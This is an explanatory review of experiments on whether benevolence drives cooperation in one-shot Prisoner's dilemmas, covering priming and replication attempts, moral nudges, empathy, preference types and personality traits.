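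The two primes may also have put people in different moods. Participants chose which kind of story to tell, and most people may find it easier to write about their own kindness than their own malice. If so, the positive group mostly recalled happy events and the negative group mostly disappointments.

Capraro and colleagues didn't measure benevolence after the writing task, so we don't know whether it changed. They could have tested this by having half of each group play a BT game or a dictator game instead of the Prisoner's dilemma. If the positive prime had raised cooperation without raising generosity to a passive stranger, benevolence would have been an unlikely explanation for the increase in cooperation.

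Even a prime that made everyone more benevolent might change few choices. With these payoffs, the altruism cutoff is 1/2, so someone whose altruism weight rises from 0.1 to 0.4 still defects. The gap in cooperation therefore depends on how many people started close to the cutoff.

After participants had written their paragraphs and made their choices, the researchers also removed 11 who hadn't taken the task seriously or had clearly misunderstood the game. This can bias the comparison if the prime affected what people wrote or how they explained their choices. With 100 people in each group, adding back three defectors to the positive group and three cooperators to the negative group would raise the p-value to about 0.07. There is no evidence that the exclusions followed this pattern, but analyzing all 311 people would have avoided this possible bias.

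Another weakness is that the baseline group didn't have to write anything. People who dislike writing could have quit the other two groups when they saw the task, so those who stayed may have been more patient on average. A better baseline group would have written about something neutral, such as a room in their home.

### How have similar primes fared?

Rand, Greene and Nowak's writing experiment is a useful guide because Capraro and colleagues copied its design. Rand and his colleagues asked 343 people to write about a time when intuition or careful reasoning had worked out well or badly. People whose stories favoured intuition, because intuition had worked out well or reasoning badly, contributed more to a public good than people whose stories favoured reasoning. The correlation between the prime and contributions was 0.141 (p = 0.009).

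Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same website with 2,136 people, following a publicly registered plan that the original researchers had agreed to. The correlation was 0.026 (p = 0.234), less than a fifth of the original. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.07, so any real effect is probably less than half the original estimate.

In the benevolence experiment, the cooperation rates of the two primed groups differed by 16 percentage points, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. This estimate comes from only about 200 people. If the true correlation were 0.026, the primes would change cooperation by about 3 percentage points.

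Rand and his colleagues replied that Mechanical Turk workers had become more familiar with such games since the original experiment. Among the 367 least experienced participants, the effect was about as large as in the original, though not significant (p = 0.108). Camerer and colleagues noted that this analysis was not preregistered and that two other public-good experiments from Mechanical Turk did replicate. FORRT's *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, a list of attempts to replicate the 2012 paper, records three replications, all of which failed. The other two tested the paper's wider claim that intuition favours cooperation.

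One experiment with the same prime did find an effect. In *Spontaneous Giving under Structural Inequality* (Lotz, 2015), 246 people played a four-person public-good game in which two players gained more from contributions than the other two. Everyone had 40 cents. The table shows the average share they contributed.

| | Story with a good outcome | Story with a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Favours intuition | 40.8% (intuition worked) | 50.5% (reasoning failed) |
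| Favours reasoning | 35.8% (reasoning worked) | 35.0% (intuition failed) |

Lotz reports that intuition increased contributions (p = 0.034). Because of how he set up the regression, this p-value applies only to the stories with bad outcomes, where the gap is 15.5 points. Among the stories with good outcomes, the gap is 5 points and could easily be due to chance. Comparing everyone in the top row with everyone in the bottom row gives a gap of 10 points (p ≈ 0.06). This is some evidence that the prime works, but much weaker evidence than a registered replication almost nine times as large.

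Unlike in the benevolence study, Lotz assigned each person one of the four topics, so he could check whether a story's outcome mattered separately from its subject. But he had no unprimed group, so he couldn't tell whether stories favouring intuition raised contributions or stories favouring reasoning lowered them. *Prosocial behavior and gender* compares the data from the original intuition experiment with an unprimed benchmark. The intuition prime made no significant difference for men (p = 0.488) or women (p = 0.478), while the reasoning prime may have lowered men's contributions (p = 0.092). As in the benevolence study, the prime that was supposed to increase cooperation didn't clearly do so.

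These results are only indirect evidence about benevolence. The intuition prime may have failed because intuition has little effect on cooperation, in which case a benevolence prime could still increase cooperation.

Priming experiments in general have also replicated poorly. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of experiments in which a cue was supposed to change people's thoughts, attitudes or behaviour. Only 17% found a significant effect in the original direction. Of the 18 replications that involved an original author, 12 succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did. The average effect in the independent replications was 0.002 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.03.

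The debate that Mac Giolla and colleagues address is mostly about subtle cues, such as words related to old age that supposedly make people walk more slowly. Writing a paragraph about one's own kindness takes more thought and isn't subtle, so it may be more likely to change behaviour. But participants can more easily guess what the researchers hope to see, and may cooperate to please them.

### Making people feel for the other player

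Inducing empathy is a more direct way to make someone care about the other player's welfare. In an experiment by Batson and Moran (1999), students read a note from the other player about a recent personal disappointment. The researchers asked some to imagine how the writer felt and others to read the note objectively. Those who imagined the writer's feelings were more likely to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's dilemma.

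Batson and Ahmad (2001) used the same method in a harder test, in which each student learned before choosing that the other player had already defected. About 45% of those who had imagined the other player's feelings cooperated anyway, compared with about 5% of the rest. The 5% is similar to the result of the London experiment in which four of 61 students cooperated after a defection.

The students already knew that the other player had defected, so optimism about her move can't explain the 45%. A wish to reciprocate and a dislike of falling behind can't explain it either, since both are reasons to defect against a defector. The students seem to have cooperated because they wanted the other player to have more money, or because they thought someone in her position deserved it. This fits the altruism formula, in which a player who puts enough weight on the other's payoff cooperates even with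 a known defector.

The 2001 experiment was small, with 60 participants, all women. The instruction to imagine someone's feelings may also have led participants to guess what response the researchers wanted. In addition, a person who has just described her troubles is no longer an ordinary anonymous stranger. The results suggest that concern for a particular person can cause cooperation with her, but people who are generally benevolent may feel much less concern for a stranger they know nothing about.

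### Asking what is right

An even simpler intervention is to ask people what they think is right before they choose. Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges*, with 257 Mechanical Turk workers playing a Prisoner's dilemma with the same doubled gifts as in the 2014 writing experiment. Some participants first said what they personally thought was morally right, some said what they thought their society considered right, and the rest chose without being asked either question.

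The cooperation rate was 32.9% among people who went straight to the decision. The two questions had similar effects, so the researchers combined them, and 48.0% of the people who answered either question cooperated (p = 0.023). The gap is 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 28 if the groups were equal in size. Everyone answered the comprehension questions before any moral question, so the moral question couldn't have affected who was screened out. Unlike the 2014 experiment, this one showed a significant increase over an untreated baseline.

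The cooperation rates of untreated participants differed between the two experiments by more than either intervention changed cooperation. With the same payoffs on the same website, 58% of untreated participants cooperated in the 2014 writing experiment and 33% in the 2019 experiment. The passage of time probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because gifts also doubled in another experiment, published by Capraro and Marcelletti in 2014, and 33.3% of untreated participants cooperated in it.

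Both experiments with the lower rate removed people who failed comprehension questions, whereas the writing experiment had no such questions. Some people who cooperated in the writing experiment may not have realised that they would earn more by keeping the money, and people who are unsure what to do may be especially easy to influence with a story about kindness. Alternatively, comprehension questions may make people more selfish by drawing attention to the choice that earns the most.

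Among 282 people who played a dictator game, the moral question also raised the average gift from 21.2% to 30.6% of the money (p = 0.005). So the same intervention increased both generosity to a passive stranger and cooperation, as one would expect if benevolence increased cooperation. But the question was about the decision people were about to make, so it could have affected each choice separately.

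Asking the moral question before an earlier game is a better test. Capraro and colleagues had 537 people play a dictator game and a prisoner's dilemma, and asked some of them the question before the first game. Half of the groups played the dictator game first, so the question was about giving to a passive stranger, and the researchers could see whether it affected cooperation a few minutes later. Cooperation didn't rise significantly after either version of the question (p = 0.110 and p = 0.309). The effects on the dictator game when it came second weren't significant either.

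When the researchers pooled all four comparisons, about 63% of the question's immediate effect carried over to the second game (p = 0.034). The 95% interval runs from 5% to 122%, so the true figure could be anywhere from almost none of the effect to all of it. The pooled result also combines people who went from a giving game to a cooperation game with people who went the other way, so it is weak evidence that anything that makes people more generous also makes them more cooperative.

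Capraro and colleagues argue that their results contradict models in which people care only about payoffs, because the question left the payoffs unchanged. The results do count against models in which the weight people put on others' payoffs is fixed. But the question might have raised that weight for a few minutes, and a model that allows such changes could explain both increases.

The researchers don't claim to know the motive, and accept that participants may have sincerely wanted to do right, worried about their reputation, or sensed what the experimenters expected. They don't see the last possibility as a problem, because people who respond to expectations are also following a norm. That is reasonable if the aim is only to increase cooperation. In a further experiment, similar questions raised donations to two real charities by about 44% among 1,662 people. But someone who cooperates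 because it seems expected may not wish the other player well, so the experiments don't establish benevolence as the cause.

### Receiving a kind act

Perhaps people become kinder after a stranger has been kind to them. Capraro and Marcelletti tested whether such kindness also makes people more cooperative. The 232 participants played the Prisoner's dilemma with 20 cents each, and the groups differed only in where the money came from.

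| Source of the 20 cents | People | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenters | 81 | 33.3% |
| A stranger who split 40 cents in a dictator game | 75 | 33.3% |
| A stranger who let them have it at no cost in the Benevolence game | 76 | 25.0% |

Neither kind act increased cooperation. The 95% interval for the effect of the dictator gift is about −15 to 15 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate increase. For the costless gift, the interval is about −22 to 6 points, which makes an increase of much more than 6 points unlikely. Adjusting for age, sex and education didn't change the conclusions. None of the recipients said that how the stranger treated them had influenced their choice.

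This experiment tests whether receiving a gift makes people kinder to a third person. The recipients hadn't chosen to be kind. A benevolent person might well cooperate more than others even if receiving a gift doesn't change how she treats a third person.

The unchanged cooperation rate doesn't show whether making people more benevolent would affect cooperation, because receiving a gift didn't measurably make them more generous. When Capraro and Marcelletti used a dictator game instead, recipients of a gift were not significantly more likely to share than other people. After the researchers excluded unreliable answers, about 15% of those who had received a dictator gift said they were passing on the kindness, but they might have shared anyway.

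## Who fits the pattern, and who does not?

Some people are generous to a passive stranger but defect, while others give little but cooperate. The table gives a rough idea of how common each combination is, using the 61 London students studied by Blanco and colleagues. A student counts as generous if she would give up £20 for herself so that she and a passive stranger each got £14 or less, and as a cooperator if she contributed anything in the two-person public-good game. The table also lists motives that could lead to each combination.

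| | Cooperates | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Generous to a passive stranger | 31 students (51%): strong concern for others; doing what seems right; enjoyment of giving; dislike of inequality, with trust in the other player | 10 students (16%): concern too weak to cover the cost of cooperating; dislike of inequality, with distrust of the other player |
| Not generous to a passive stranger | 13 students (21%): a wish to return expected cooperation; a wish for a larger total, if giving doesn't raise it; confusion | 7 students (11%): self-interest; dislike of others getting ahead; doubt that the other player exists |

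These shares depend on how much it costs to be generous. Judging by the $1 BT game, about 90% of people would be in the top row if the gift were free, and most of the exceptions would be generous people who defect. In an ordinary dictator game, more people keep everything, so more of the exceptions are cooperators who give nothing.

### Telling the motives apart

Someone who only wants the pair to earn as much as possible has no reason to give in an ordinary dictator game, because the money just changes hands. She has a reason to cooperate in the 10-cent Prisoner's dilemma, because each gift adds 5 cents to the total. But this motive can't explain the 13 London students, because splitting the money at £14 each raised the total from £20 to £28.

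Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002) and Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel (2004) studied the desire to raise the total payoff with choices such as 400 for each person or 400 for the chooser and 750 for the other. The unequal option raises the total, but it also helps the other person. With two people, giving the other person's payoff a weight below 1 relative to one's own is mathematically the same as caring partly about one's own payoff and partly about the total. An experimenter needs a third person to distinguish a desire to help someone from a desire to raise the total. For example, the chooser could decide whether the poorer of two strangers gets €1 or the richer gets €3.

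Warm glow is the satisfaction of giving, regardless of how much the recipient gains. In the model by Cooper and colleagues, the players who enjoy cooperating have this motive. An experimenter can test for it by raising the benefit of giving while keeping the cost fixed. In the online experiment that multiplied transfers by 2 to 10, people could transfer up to 10 cents, and they transferred only about 2 cents more at the highest multiplier than at the lowest. They cared somewhat about the benefit, but much of their giving didn't depend on it. Warm glow could explain that, but so could a rule of thumb such as giving half.

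A person who wants to repay kindness may give nothing to a stranger who has done nothing for her, and still cooperate with someone she expects to cooperate. Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2016), in *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*, measured this motive by having 256 Mechanical Turk workers divide 10 points with a partner. The workers gave away 3.20 points on average when they knew nothing about the partner. They rewarded help a little, giving 3.74 when the partner had passed up an option that would have left the workers with nothing. They didn't punish harm, giving 3.28 when the partner's choice had denied them a better payoff.

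### Doing what seems right

Someone might also give and cooperate because both seem right. Capraro and Rand tested this with their three-person game, in which the chooser picks either 13 cents for everyone or an unequal option with a larger total. People who picked whichever option the instructions called "nice" tended to cooperate more in a Prisoner's dilemma and give more as dictators. They found the same pattern in dictator giving among 263 people when the instructions called the options more or less "fair" or "generous" instead.

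People might have picked the nice option because they thought most others would. To test this, Capraro and Rand showed 496 people the choices of five earlier participants, four of whom had picked the same option. Whichever option those four had picked, people who chose the nice one still gave more in the dictator game. So copying others doesn't explain the link with giving. Copying could still matter in a Prisoner's dilemma, where a player's payoff depends on what the other person does.

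However, the unequal option in the original game paid the chooser 2 cents more, so a selfish person would take it and then defect or keep her money in the dictator game. When the instructions called the equal option nice, the people who chose it could have looked more cooperative only because selfish people had chosen the other one. *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice* (Tappin and Capraro, 2018) pointed out this flaw and removed the extra 2 cents. It also stopped presenting the nice choice as a change to an existing division, since some people may prefer acting to leaving things as they are.

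The reversal persisted among the 784 people analysed. Those who chose the option the instructions favoured had given more as dictators than those who did not. The amounts were 3.4 cents out of 10 versus 2.4 when the instructions favoured the equal option, and 3.2 versus 2.5 when they favoured the unequal one. These gaps are about half as large as in the original dictator experiment, so the flaws may have inflated the earlier result.

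Tappin and Capraro expected the same result in the Prisoner's dilemma but didn't test it. The evidence for that game is weaker than it appears. Self-interest could explain why cooperation differed so much when the equal option was the nice one, and the difference in the other direction depends on about 14 people.

The moral motive may not extend to every kind of cooperation either. In *Preferences for efficiency, rather than preferences for morality, drive cooperation* (2019), participants played a stag hunt, in which cooperating pays more than defecting if the other player cooperates too, before making the same kind of three-person choice. Each player got 40 cents if both cooperated, while a player who defected got 25 cents whatever the other did. A preference for larger total payoffs explained cooperation in the stag hunt better than a wish to do right.

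### Six ways to describe what people want

In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020) compared six utility functions using the choices of 96 Zürich students. The payoffs were 50 for T, 30 for R, 10 for P and 5 for S. Each student decided what to do as first player, and as second player after either first move. The students also estimated how likely others were to cooperate in each case.

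As second players, 45 students always defected, 36 cooperated only if the first player had, 9 always cooperated, and 6 did the opposite of the first player. Of those 36, 92% also cooperated as first players, compared with 29% of the students who always defected as second players.

The researchers sorted the students into eight groups by their three choices and chose the parameters that fitted each group best. They then counted how many students' choices each function could explain, given what the students expected of others.

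| Utility function | What the player values | Students explained, out of 96 | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Her own payoff | 27 (28%) | 0.16 |
| Altruism | Her own payoff and a fixed fraction of the other's | 42 (44%) | 0.02 |
| Inequity aversion | Her own payoff, minus a penalty for any gap | 58 (60%) | 0.28 |
| Conditional welfare | Both payoffs, with more weight on the other's when she is ahead | 79 (82%) | 0.26 |
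| Reciprocity | As above, but with less concern for a player who defected | 80 (83%) | 0.26 |
| *Homo moralis* | Her own payoff, and what she would earn if others acted as she does | 80 (83%) | 0.33 |

A flexible function can explain more students simply because it allows more kinds of behaviour. To correct for this, the adjusted score takes the share of students a function explains and subtracts the share of possible behaviour it allows. The score comes from a stricter comparison that uses four groups based only on choices as second player.

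Fixed altruism can't explain the choices here for the same reason as in the London sequential game. A student needs an altruism weight of at least 0.8 to return cooperation but only 0.125 to cooperate after a defection. Anyone who returns cooperation should therefore also cooperate after a defection, but 36 students returned cooperation and defected after a defection.

Inequity aversion can explain those students but not the 15 who cooperated after a defection. Conditional welfare allows both patterns. The reciprocity function has an extra parameter but explains only one more student.

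*Homo moralis* has the highest adjusted score, but conditional welfare does best in another comparison of the four groups, which uses BIC, a standard measure that penalises extra parameters. The experiment is therefore better evidence against fixed altruism than for any single alternative.

*Homo moralis* could also explain why some cooperators keep everything as dictators. Suppose a player gives weight k to what she would earn if everyone acted as she does, and weight 1 − k to her actual payoff. In the 10-cent Prisoner's dilemma, universal cooperation would earn her 5 cents more than universal defection, but cooperating lowers her actual payoff by 10 cents. She cooperates if 5k is at least 10(1 − k), which means k is at least 2/3, whatever she expects the other player to do.

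Now suppose she plays a dictator game with $10 and has an equal chance of being the giver or the recipient. If everyone gave away the same amount, she would earn $5 on average, whatever that amount was. Her moral rule gives her no reason to share, so she keeps the money unless k is exactly 1. By contrast, 89% of the people Capraro and Rand asked said giving half was the right thing to do. Two people who want to act morally may therefore behave differently as dictators.

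### How many types of people are there?

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, had 174 Swiss university students make many choices between ways of dividing money. They used a statistical method that finds groups of people with similar preferences without specifying in advance what those preferences are. Three types fitted best, and none was purely selfish:

| Type | Share of students | Would pay to give $1 to someone with less | Would pay to give $1 to someone with more |
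|---|---|---|---|
| Strong altruists | About 40% | 86 cents | 19 cents |
| Moderate altruists | About 50% | 15 cents | 7 cents |
| Behindness averse | About 10% | Nothing | Nothing; would pay to reduce that person's income |

These types could produce much of the pattern in the 2014 experiment. Both altruistic types, who together make up about 90% of people, should give when giving is free. But a moderate altruist should never cooperate in the 10-cent Prisoner's dilemma, because she would have to give up 10 cents for the other player to gain 15. A strong altruist should cooperate only if she thinks the other player has at least a 79% chance of cooperating.

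| Other player's choice | Strong altruist's utility if she cooperates | If she defects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 15.0 | 13.4 | +1.6 |
| Defects | 4.0 | 10.0 | −6.0 |

The amounts she would pay imply weights of about 0.46 on a poorer person's payoff and 0.16 on a richer person's, with the rest on her own. This calculation leaves out reciprocity, which would make her somewhat more willing to cooperate with someone she expects to be kind.

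If every strong altruist cooperated and nobody else did, the correlation between free giving and cooperation could be only 0.27. Half of all people would be benevolent defectors, even though everyone acted consistently. The average strong altruist would also keep her money in an ordinary dictator game, because she would pay 86 cents but not a full dollar to give a stranger a dollar. Some strong altruists would share, since individuals vary around that average.

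The types probably don't explain all cooperation. By this calculation, at most 40% of people should cooperate, and only if they are very optimistic, but nearly half cooperate in the average experiment. Some moderate altruists may cooperate because it seems right or because they misunderstand the game.

Bruhin and colleagues report that the three types kept similar preferences over time and that nearly every student clearly belonged to one type. They also used each student's type to predict her behavior in other games involving trust, rewards and punishment. The predictions were almost as good as those based on a separate estimate of each student's preferences, although they needed 12 parameters instead of 640. One clear failure was that behindness-averse students sometimes repaid trust, which the model predicts they would never do.

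The shares may be very different outside a university. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study by Rudolf Kerschbamer and Daniel Müller of 3,500 people in a German internet panel. About two-thirds of them disliked inequality both when they were ahead and when they were behind, a type that did not emerge among the Swiss students. If most people dislike inequality in this way, cooperation should depend more on trust in the other player, and a free gift that puts a stranger ahead should be less common.

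Another approach is to classify people by how they play a wide range of games. In *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016) varied the payoffs T and S so that the same people faced several kinds of two-person conflict. They identified four main types, which they called envious, optimistic, pessimistic and trustful. But the other player always had a choice too, so the types don't show who would be generous to a passive stranger.

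Labels based on a single game can also mislead. A player with conditional welfare preferences must put a weight of at least 0.44 on a poorer player's payoff to return cooperation in the Zürich game. In the London game, with payoffs of £17, £14, £10 and £7, the minimum is only 0.30. Someone with a weight of 0.4 would be a conditional cooperator in London and a defector in Zürich. For *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2022), Baader, Gächter and colleagues therefore had the same people play eight sequential Prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs.

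### Polite people and compassionate people

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits. One of them, agreeableness, combines compassion (concern for other people's feelings) and politeness (respect for others and for social rules). A rival six-trait system includes honesty-humility, the tendency to be sincere, modest and unwilling to exploit people.

In their experiment with real payments, Zhao and colleagues compared these traits with a dictator gift and a free gift of 0 to 10 points.

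| Trait | Correlation with dictator gift | Correlation with free gift |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| Politeness | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Compassion | 0.17 | −0.09 |

Honesty-humility was associated with giving only when giving cost the giver money. People who dislike taking advantage of others may see keeping the whole $10 as greedy, but they gain nothing by refusing a stranger a gift that costs them nothing. People higher in politeness gave slightly more overall. Compassion had no clear relation to giving in the dictator game once the researchers adjusted for politeness.

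*Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2017) reports similar results for three of the same traits in 340 people. Dictator giving had a correlation of 0.30 with honesty-humility, 0.20 with politeness and 0.13 with compassion. The correlation with compassion fell to 0.03 after adjustment for politeness. But compassionate people spent more of their own money to compensate someone whom a dictator had left with nothing (correlation 0.32).

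Compassion may therefore matter mainly when someone seems to need help. An anonymous stranger in a laboratory game has no obvious problem, unlike the player in Batson and Moran's experiment who described a recent disappointment.

Zhao and colleagues also cite a study linking honesty-humility to cooperation in the Prisoner's dilemma. A reluctance to exploit people could explain why dictator givers cooperate. But it is a poor explanation for the link between free giving and cooperation in the 2014 experiment, because honesty-humility had almost no relation to free giving. Studies linking agreeableness to cooperation mostly treat it as a single trait, so it is less clear whether politeness or compassion matters more in the Prisoner's dilemma.

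### Gender, experience and country

Whether men or women look more benevolent depends on the task. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with real payments, women gave more as dictators (3.8 points against 3.1), but men gave more when giving was free (7.6 against 6.5). Men also gave more in the free task when the money was imaginary. One possible reason is that women care more about equality. *Gender differences in the equity-efficiency trade-off* (2019) reports that women favoured equal payoffs over a larger total more than men did, whichever option the instructions presented as moral.

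Women also cooperate slightly more often than men in one-shot Prisoner's dilemmas. If a study pools the sexes and measures benevolence with a free task, on which men are more benevolent, this difference would slightly weaken the overall correlation between benevolence and cooperation. If the study uses a dictator game instead, in which women give more, the difference would slightly strengthen the correlation. These average differences don't show whether giving predicts cooperation better among men or among women.

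Experience may weaken the link by reducing cooperation. The Spanish students played ten one-shot games, and cooperation reached zero at some point in three of the four groups. When nobody cooperates, generosity can't predict cooperation. So a study of new players could find a clear link when a study of experienced players finds none, even if both groups are equally generous.

Some evidence suggests that the link differs between countries, though it comes from dictator and public-good games rather than the Prisoner's dilemma. Reigstad and colleagues found that dictator giving was more closely correlated with public-good contributions in the United States than in Sweden (p ≈ 0.02) or Austria (p ≈ 0.007). But the samples may also have differed in age, education or experience with experiments, so nationality isn't necessarily the reason.

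### When an average hides two groups

A moderate correlation can arise even if benevolence matters more for some people than for others. Suppose 200 people play a giving game and a Prisoner's dilemma. Half of them trust strangers and half don't, and in each half 50 people give and 50 keep their money.

| | Givers who cooperate | Keepers who cooperate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting people | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 0.60 |
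| Distrustful people | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 0 |
| Everyone | 65 of 100 (65%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.30 |

Trusting people's gifts predict their choices correctly 80% of the time, but distrustful people's gifts don't help predict their choices at all, so the overall correlation of 0.30 describes neither group.

To test whether giving predicts cooperation better in some groups than in others, researchers have to measure trust, or whatever else they think matters, separately from those two choices. If they instead sorted people by whether their giving matched their cooperation, one group would fit the pattern perfectly because of how it was selected. They would also need about 325 people in each group to distinguish a correlation of 0.4 in one from 0.2 in another with 80% power, compared with about 85 people in total to detect an overall correlation of 0.3.
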